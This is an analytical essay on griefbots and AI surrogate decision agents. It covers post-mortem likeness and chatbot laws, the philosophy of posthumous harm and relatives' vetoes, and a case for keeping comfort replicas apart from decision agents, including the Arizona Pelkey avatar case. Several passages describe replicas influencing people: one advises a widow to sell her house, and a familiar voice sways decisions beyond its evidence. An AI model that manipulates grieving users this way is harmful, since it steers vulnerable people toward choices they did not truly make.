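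The person can leave these rights to anyone. A clause in her will giving "everything else" to a charity would give the charity the rights to her likeness too. If she hasn't transferred them, the rights go to her family, who can use them only with the agreement of members holding more than half. Suppose an actress leaves a husband and two children. He holds half and each child a quarter, so he needs one child's agreement, while the children can't authorise anything without him. If she leaves only a son and a daughter, each holds exactly half and either can block a replica, although the same rule may prevent the one who objects from suing alone. Heirs can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state.

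New York's rule on digital replicas is narrower. It protects people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living and were domiciled in the state when they died. The protection lasts 40 years and applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021, according to Ochoa's *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. Producers could once avoid liability by stating prominently in the credits that a replica was unauthorised. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that defence, so a producer who knowingly uses an unauthorised replica is now liable even with such a disclaimer. The change took effect on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm MSK.

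Washington State already gave everyone a property right in their voice and likeness that passes to their heirs, as National Law Review explains, and from 11 June 2026 the right also covers a "forged digital likeness". Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) reports that civil penalties can reach $3,000, with further damages for mental suffering or humiliation. The mother would have had this right if she had lived in Washington. But the law targets advertising and products, and a court would have to decide whether a paid griefbot in her voice counts as a product, while her son's home-made version looks safer.

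In states that recognise the right of publicity after death, it lasts from 10 to 100 years, according to *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity*. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give every individual control over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. Both chambers still had to pass it before it could become law.

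### Labels and chatbot laws

Chinese rules issued in 2022 require providers of tools that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get separate consent, but don't specify who can consent for the dead. Later rules require labels on synthetic content. The Civil Code is more useful to Qiao's family because it lets a dead person's spouse, children or parents bring a claim when someone infringes on the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. But they can usually bring a claim only after they have found the video.

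The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that they did, unless the use is purely personal. Neither duty requires the provider or user to have permission. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for both duties. Its definition of a deepfake refers to "existing persons", so whether it covers the dead is open to argument.

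European data protection law stops covering the mother when she dies, but it still covers living people who appear in her messages. The sister may therefore have a stronger claim against a company over the messages she sent her mother than anyone has over those her mother sent.

US laws on companion chatbots probably cover some griefbots. FPF's *The Chatbot Moment* warns that small changes in a definition can greatly affect which products a bill covers. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A griefbot that remembered the son's bad day from the previous evening seems to fit, while an archive that only played his mother's tapes probably wouldn't. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of product.

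Where such laws do apply, they protect the son. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts the requirements in state bills under disclosure, age checks, content safety, harm prevention and data protection. A company could meet the requirements under all five headings without finding out whether his mother had agreed to be imitated.

### Whether the dead can be wronged

American likeness laws mostly avoid this question by treating the likeness as property. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, a California Law Review article, explains that US law generally ends a person's claims to dignity and privacy at death. There are small exceptions, such as a Rhode Island law that allows lawsuits over defamatory obituaries published within three months of the death.

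The philosophical case for this position goes back to Epicurus, who argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist once it arrives. On this view, the mother can't be embarrassed by anything her replica says. A replica can wrong only the living, such as a son it misleads or a daughter it upsets.

The philosopher George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as she was in life. If the mother wanted nobody to put words in her mouth, a later replica makes it true that, while she was alive, her wish was going to be defeated. This does not require the replica to cause anything in the past. Pitcher observed that if the world were destroyed during the next presidency, the current president would already be the second-to-last, though nobody could know it yet.

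But the supposed harm made no difference to her life as she experienced it. Pitcher's answer will probably convince only people who think someone can be harmed without feeling it, for instance by a spouse's undiscovered affair.

Some supporters of combined agents argue that a digital double could benefit an architect by helping to finish her cathedral after her death. They thereby accept, perhaps without meaning to, that events after her death can serve her interests. If so, such events can presumably damage her interests too, and a replica that endorses a building she would have despised might do that.

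An Epicurean can still support consent rules, because living people want to know that others will respect their instructions after they die. That is one reason to enforce wills. Shi and DiFranzo mention a proposal by Harbinja and colleagues for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which would work similarly. Spitale and Germani add an older concern, common to many cultures, about treating the dead with respect. They also relay a warning that people could use griefbots to act out fantasies or degrade the dead person. Such uses would trouble many people who doubt that the dead have interests.

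The opposing worry is the "dead hand", control by people whom the results no longer affect. *A Right to Be Left Dead* favours a narrow right that gives way to critical interests of the living, and it notes that claims on behalf of the dead weaken with time. Historians and satirists need some freedom to imitate the dead. But a refusal to be imitated burdens most survivors fairly little, and certainly less than an instruction to keep a replica running for twenty years, so the refusal deserves more weight.

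Most people leave no instruction about replicas, and their silence is a poor basis for putting one in public or letting it handle money. There is less reason to forbid a son from privately texting a replica built from messages he already has, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a ban.

### Whether relatives should have a veto

Relatives have good reasons to want the right to refuse a replica. They may have known the dead person best, a replica can hurt them directly, and the dead person can't object. Qiao's father would have been spared the video if its maker had needed his permission.

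But relatives can't always be trusted to protect a dead person's wishes. One may be estranged, or may have abused her. Another may want to suppress an unflattering account of the family. If Bommer's replica had needed the approval of every close relative, one reluctant cousin could have overridden the clear decision he made while he was dying.

Giving every relative a veto also lets the most reluctant one decide. If five relatives each had an independent 20% chance of objecting, at least one would object in about two-thirds of families. Relatives influence each other, so this figure is only a rough guide, but larger families would generally find it harder to create a replica.

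Shi and DiFranzo's alternative, a right to be heard without a veto, works reasonably well for a private replica. The sister could have her own messages and photographs removed, and her brother could keep the rest. Once a replica circulates in public, a close relative's objection should count for much more. Unless the dead person clearly agreed, a platform ought to stop showing it while somebody reviews the complaint, with exceptions for satire and biography.

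Kinship can still be a bad guide to who should decide. Suppose an actress dies in California without a will or a husband, leaving a daughter who hadn't spoken to her for ten years and a friend who visited every week. The daughter, not the friend, would inherit the rights to her likeness. The actress could have left those rights to the friend with one sentence in a valid will, but if her likeness had no commercial value, that sentence would have been little more than a request.

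## The case for keeping the two products apart

Even complete permission wouldn't settle whether one product should do both jobs. The mother could have signed over every right to her messages, voice and likeness, and the replica might still predict her choices badly even if it comforted her son well.

### Who proposes separation

No published work seems to argue outright that griefbots and decision agents should be separate products, but different writers have each made part of the argument.

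In the work on medical decisions, Ahmad comes closest to arguing for this separation. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, he expects that within a decade families may talk to agents that explain treatment options in the patient's own style, learned from her writing or speech. He accepts that this could be comforting, but warns that it "blurs the boundary between assistance and emotional manipulation". An empathetic tone could push a family towards a decision without anyone intending it, and he counts this as a reason not to give such systems a human persona. He asks for "affective neutrality", a tone that leaves people free to deliberate. He adds that, because the stakes are so high, perhaps nobody should use agents that talk like the patient.

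His warning concerns the relatives of living patients, so it supports taking the mother's voice out of the decision agent. It does not count against giving her son a griefbot after she dies.

Among writers on griefbots, Spitale and Germani come closest to arguing for this separation. They think an ethical digital ghost should serve only to preserve a legacy or support grief, and they rule out "legal substitution". They want "tools of memory, not instruments of influence", with very little power to act. They warn of a user who makes life decisions "because my AI mom said so". Yet they list agents that carry out a dead person's ethical wishes among the future systems that may be benign. They seem to object to griefbots doing this work, but not to other software doing it.

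Sim and colleagues, whose volunteers trained an agent to decide about CPR, don't propose two products either, but they do call for limits on the agent. They say designers should specify which new information can change its recommendations and who may supply it. The agent should also disclose what it can't account for, such as future medical advances, and log the reasons for major changes so that doctors and relatives can check them. A company could probably meet these demands more easily in a product with a single purpose, though Sim and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

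In one paper, Earp and co-authors distinguish doppelgängers built for a task from those built for a relationship. The distinction is between kinds of model, so one company could still sell both in a single app.

### Five premises

Put together, the argument for separate products rests on five claims.

1. Different people depend on them. The son is both the user of a griefbot and the person it is supposed to help. He and the doctor would use a decision agent, but the mother would bear the consequences, and she can't complain about the service.
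2. Success means something different in each. A griefbot can succeed by feeling right to the son. A decision agent succeeds only if it matches what his mother would have chosen.
3. Mistakes cost different amounts. If a griefbot uses the wrong pet name, the son winces and closes the app. If a decision agent wrongly reports that his mother would refuse resuscitation, she may die.
4. They need different rules for updating and shutting down. While the mother can speak, only she should be able to change what a decision agent records about her wishes, and its medical work ends when she dies. A griefbot starts work after that, takes corrections from the son, and should stop when he has had enough.
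5. A familiar voice can persuade people more than its evidence justifies.

Most of these differences don't require two products. A phone can be both a camera and a torch because improving the camera doesn't make the torch dimmer. The argument for separating them holds only if doing one job well makes the system worse, or more dangerous, at the other.

In the mother's case, the two jobs would hardly have overlapped, because she lived for only a few weeks after her stroke and the doctor's questions ended before her son's began. But suppose she had lived for six years with advanced dementia, and her son had spent his evenings talking to a replica of her as she used to be. (It wouldn't strictly be a griefbot while she was alive, but he would be using it like one.) Whenever it said something harsh, he told it that she would never talk like that. In the sixth year, a doctor asked whether she would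 want a feeding tube. After six years of his corrections, the replica would seem more like her to him than ever, but it would be a poor guide to her wishes.

One system can also do both jobs after a death, as happened when the replica that had been comforting the widow advised her to sell the house.

The evidence for the premise about voices is indirect. Sim and colleagues cite research in which an agent's emotional framing and manner swayed non-experts in particular. Their own agent had no cloned voice, yet people adopted its view in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted them. Sim and colleagues suspect that just presenting the agent as personalised may have increased people's trust. No published study seems to have tested whether relatives are more likely to follow a recommendation when they hear it in the patient's voice.

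### Replica A and replica B

Suppose a company has built two replicas of each of 100 people. Replica A feels right to 90% of relatives but predicts only 60% of the person's choices. Replica B feels right to 60% of relatives and predicts 90% of the choices. The company can afford to keep only one.

| Out of 100 families | Replica A | Replica B |
|---|---|---|
| It feels right to the relative | 90 | 60 |
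| It predicts the person's choice correctly | 60 | 90 |
| It feels right and predicts wrongly | 36 | 6 |
| Average of the first two rows | 75 | 75 |

If the company goes by user ratings, it will keep A. Relatives can't report A's 40 wrong predictions, because the only people who could identify them are unconscious or dead. The third row is the most worrying. Assuming that how lifelike a replica seems is unrelated to its accuracy, 36 families would have a version of A that seemed entirely like the person but was wrong about what she wanted, compared with six families for B.

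A more careful company might average the two scores, but this produces a tie, and any extra weight on ratings then favors A. Ratings are likely to get that extra weight because every conversation can produce one, whereas measuring accuracy takes a separate study.

A is a fine griefbot. A company could offer the two replicas as separate products, giving the doctor B while the patient is alive and the son A after the funeral. Each would then have the replica that better suits their purpose.

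These invented numbers make the conflict as sharp as possible. Nobody has published both scores for the same set of replicas. A good enough model might score 90% on both, and then one product would be enough. But the company couldn't tell from ratings that it had such a model, so it would still have to test the predictions separately and refuse to release a replica for medical use if the replica failed, however much families liked it.

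### Five levels of separation

Separating two products can mean giving them different icons on a phone, or having different companies run them under different contracts. These two kinds of separation prevent different problems.

| Level | What it means | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The decision agent has its own screen, with no cloned voice and no first-person mode | Affection for the replica adds weight to a recommendation |
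| Model | Mourners' ratings and corrections never train the model that predicts choices | A pleasing replica beats an accurate one |
| Data | The decision agent reads dated originals and nothing that a griefbot has generated | An invented remark comes back later as evidence |
| Legal mandate | Each product has its own written permission, responsible person and end date | Consent to an imitation passes for authority to decide |
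| Provider | Different companies run the two products | A company uses a mourner's attachment to steer a decision that it profits from |

A separate interface is the cheapest of these measures and the easiest for a family to see, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate. Replica A's predictions would still be wrong four times in ten if a company removed its voice and presented them on a plain grey form.

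A company can build both models from the same general language model, provided that it trains them on different things. Ahmad suggests putting a configurable layer of software, which he calls "ethics middleware", between the part of a system that makes predictions and the screen that people see. A company could use this layer to remove endearments when the system is used in a hospital. But filtering the output can't undo what a model has learned from six years of a son's corrections, so it would be a poor substitute for separate training.

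A designer could most easily overlook the data level. The son's replica might say, "I never wanted tubes, love", and the product might save the conversation to its memory of her. A decision agent that searched the same memory a year later for her views on tube feeding would find a clear statement in her own style. A record of where each item came from would prevent the agent from mistaking this for something she had said. Ahmad wants the notes behind a do-not-resuscitate order to show who raised the subject, in what language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. A sentence that a chatbot made up would have no such history, so the agent could reject it.

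The two products also need to weigh real messages differently. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes Ms. P, a patient in intensive care whose children have to decide whether she should have dialysis. She had tended to show her friends a happy face on Facebook. Her cheerful posts would suit a griefbot well, since that is how many people knew her, but they could badly mislead an agent that had to judge how much illness she would put up with.

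Legally, separation means that granting one of the four permissions (to keep data, imitate, predict or act) doesn't grant the others. It also makes someone accountable for each product. Ahmad wants hospitals to identify who authorised, reviewed and carried out each recommendation, whereas a griefbot subscription in the son's name identifies only who is paying.

Using different providers is the most burdensome level of separation, because the family has two contracts and two companies that can fail or leak the messages. This is hardly worthwhile for a private replica that nobody consults about anything important. It makes more sense when the company could earn money from the decision, as with the widow's house, because having no financial interest is a more reliable safeguard than any internal rule. For an agent that doctors or banks might rely on, the other four levels look like a reasonable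 minimum.

### Chris Pelkey's avatar in court

The argument came closest to a real test in an Arizona courtroom. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Chris Pelkey during a confrontation at a traffic light, and a jury later convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. After ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the 2025 sentencing hearing, his family played an AI-generated video of him. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court* (2025), the avatar began by saying it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI".

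His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the avatar's words. In her script, Pelkey forgave Horcasitas and said they could have been friends in another life. The video combined the avatar with real footage of Pelkey.

Judge Todd Lang said of the AI video of the victim, "I loved that AI." He thought the forgiveness was genuine and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He then imposed the maximum, 10.5 years. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. The sentence was therefore a year and a half longer than the state had requested, rather than the one year reported in early coverage such as ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

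Horcasitas's lawyer told reporters that he had received no notice that the family would use AI, according to the television station KVIA. The defense hadn't objected at the hearing, so on appeal Horcasitas had to show a fundamental error, which is harder to show than an ordinary one. He argued that the lifelike video gave imagined statements an authority they didn't deserve. The state answered that the video reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, and that it was consistent with something he had written. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from any other shown at such hearings, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

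On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and threw out the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the judges had no objection to the real footage but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as Pelkey's own. They compared it with photographs from an earlier case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to prejudicing the judge but had at least recorded a real event. The judges wrote that the avatar "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim himself thought, and that "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error", despite the avatar's opening announcement.

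The video is a useful test because a different speaker can deliver the same words, although it was neither a griefbot, since nobody could converse with it, nor a decision agent. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is ready to read the script herself at the new hearing. If she does, everyone in the room will hear it as a sister's belief about her brother. Coming from his face, the script led an experienced judge to speak of "his obvious forgiveness", even though the avatar had told him a few minutes earlier that it was AI-generated.

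OPB reports that the video helped the family heal, and Wales told Gault that she meant it to sway the judge. If the two products had been kept apart, the family could still have watched the video at home, but it would not have been part of the sentencing.

The case doesn't show how much the video influenced the judge, or in which direction. He heard a message of forgiveness, then imposed a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted, and the appeal judges admitted that they couldn't tell from the record exactly what part the video had played. Wales considers the famous remark an unfair soundbite from about half an hour of comments. She expects the same judge, who has already seen the video, to conduct the new hearing, so it won't be a clean comparison. The hearing had no date in early October.

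Spitale and Germani had already objected to this use of the avatar for a different reason. They argued that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no data about him could include that experience. This is fair, but the same reasoning would count against advance directives and most of what relatives say at a bedside. The court's reason is narrower and more useful. People may guess what someone would have said, as long as they present it as a guess.

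### Objections

Separation depends on people noticing which product they are using, and they may not. In the study by Manning and colleagues, participants called a third-person narrator "grandpa" despite its introduction. The researchers attribute this partly to the format, since both versions were conversations and participants reshaped them into the ones they wanted. A decision agent could avoid this by producing a page instead of chatting. The page might list the mother's statements with their dates, give an estimate, and note what was missing. The son is less likely to address a page like this as "Mum", although nobody has tested this with relatives in a hospital.

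A harder objection to answer is that a plain page can persuade people too. Sim and colleagues found that participants saw their agent as a neutral party, and one man wanted it to "remove the emotion part". Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that families and doctors would treat a numerical prediction as the answer. US courts generally put what a patient would have chosen ahead of her best interests, so if the software worked well, doctors might feel obliged to follow it. Taking away the mother's voice therefore removes one source of unearned trust but leaves another. Still, the son can at least ask what a percentage is based on, which he may find harder to do when the prediction comes in his mother's voice.

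Supporters of a combined agent also point out that both products need the same data, but separate products can use the same archive. The family could keep that archive under its own control and give each product read-only access. If the mother had corrected a date or withdrawn a letter, the change would apply to both products. Sharing an archive gives up some protection against leaks, because one theft would expose everything. But it still keeps the griefbot's inventions out of the record, which is the most important protection at the data level.

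### The comfort of hearing it from her

Families might accept a hard decision more readily if they heard it in a familiar voice. A son who has to agree that doctors should stop treating his mother may spend years wondering whether he betrayed her. Hearing her voice say, "It's all right, let me go", might spare him some of that doubt. This benefit would matter a lot if it were real.

But the voice would soothe him just as well if the prediction were wrong. With an agent that is right 70% of the time, 30 families in 100 would be at peace with a choice the patient wouldn't have made, and those patients would get treatment they didn't want or miss treatment they did want.

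The voice could also make things worse for a son who disagreed. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine Ms. P's children concluding that dialysis wouldn't help her while an algorithm recommends it. They expect the family to be distressed as they try to decide whether three-year-old Facebook posts apply. If the algorithm had used her voice, her children would also have had to refuse what sounded like a plea from their mother.

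An agent may not need a mother's voice to relieve her children's guilt. One of Sim and colleagues' participants suggested using the agent as "an independent assessor or recommender", so that the hardest decisions wouldn't fall directly on another participant's children. That relief depends on the agent being separate from their mother. Other participants thought the agent lacked empathy, and one expected families to prefer a health professional's advice to a robot's. All of these participants were imagining a future decision, and none had tried an agent with a cloned voice.

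The mother could better give her family this comfort by recording a video while she can. In two minutes, she could explain what she wants and tell her son not to feel guilty, and the message would have her own voice and authority. The Arizona judges made a similar distinction when they allowed the genuine footage of Pelkey. Most people never make such a recording, just as most never write an advance directive.

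### One tool for everything

Planning for death is tedious, and some people would like to do it all in one place. Participants in Sim and colleagues' study saw value in a comprehensive system that would help with financial and medical choices, gather their information, and show relatives and doctors how they had made their decisions. One imagined the agent as a "buddy" that would grow with her over the years.

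This is a good reason to combine planning tasks, but it is weaker support for an agent that both decides and consoles. Participants wanted help with their own plans, which is different from wanting an imitation of themselves for their children to talk to. A single planning app could ask about resuscitation, money and griefbots, then pass the answers to separate products, each requiring its own signature. Some participants also distrusted an agent that kept adapting and preferred the stability of a document like a lasting power of attorney.

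General-purpose chatbots make the two products harder to keep apart than dedicated griefbots do. An app such as Doubao can play a dead relative and also answer questions about wills and house prices. When a user makes both products out of one app, its designer can't separate them. A griefbot company could have its replica of a mother decline practical questions like these and refer her son to her original messages, though he may resent the interruption. The makers of a general chatbot may not know that it is playing his mother.

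The people asked to act on a decision are in a better position to insist on keeping the two products apart. A doctor can refuse to treat the son's chat log as evidence of his mother's wishes, and a bank can refuse an instruction from a replica. Similarly, the Arizona court didn't stop anyone from making an avatar of a dead man, but it wouldn't let a criminal sentence be based on one.

### Designs in between

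In Ahmad's example, a neutral agent might tell a family that, according to earlier notes, the patient preferred comfort and wanted to avoid a ventilator. It would put the probability that comfort care matched her wishes at 90% and offer to show them the evidence. This is much better than delivering the same message in her voice, and it would be better still if the evidence came first. The probability also has to be calibrated, so that among 100 patients for whom the agent gives a figure of 90%, about 90 wanted comfort care.

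Ahmad doesn't want such agents to be cold. He would like them to help people explore their values before a crisis, and he hopes the agents' explanations will encourage empathy. A warm manner seems much safer at that stage, because the mother can still correct the agent if it misunderstands her.

Sim and colleagues distinguish a static advocate, which replays a person's stated preferences without adapting them, from an active one, which argues on the person's behalf and may keep changing. They leave open when each is appropriate. A static advocate could sensibly use the mother's recordings, since it would add nothing to them. An active one would have to compose new arguments, and if it delivered them in her voice, it would have the same fault as Pelkey's avatar.

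The need for separation therefore depends heavily on how much a system makes up. Spitale and Germani think a digital ghost should work more like an archive than a generator. One memorial archive could serve both the son and the doctor fairly safely, though it could still mislead them by playing a single clip. If they heard his mother's message about her brother's ventilator in her own voice, it would be very hard to dispute, even if she had taken it back in an email the following week. For the doctor's question, the archive should list everything she said on the subject, with dates, before letting her son play any recordings.
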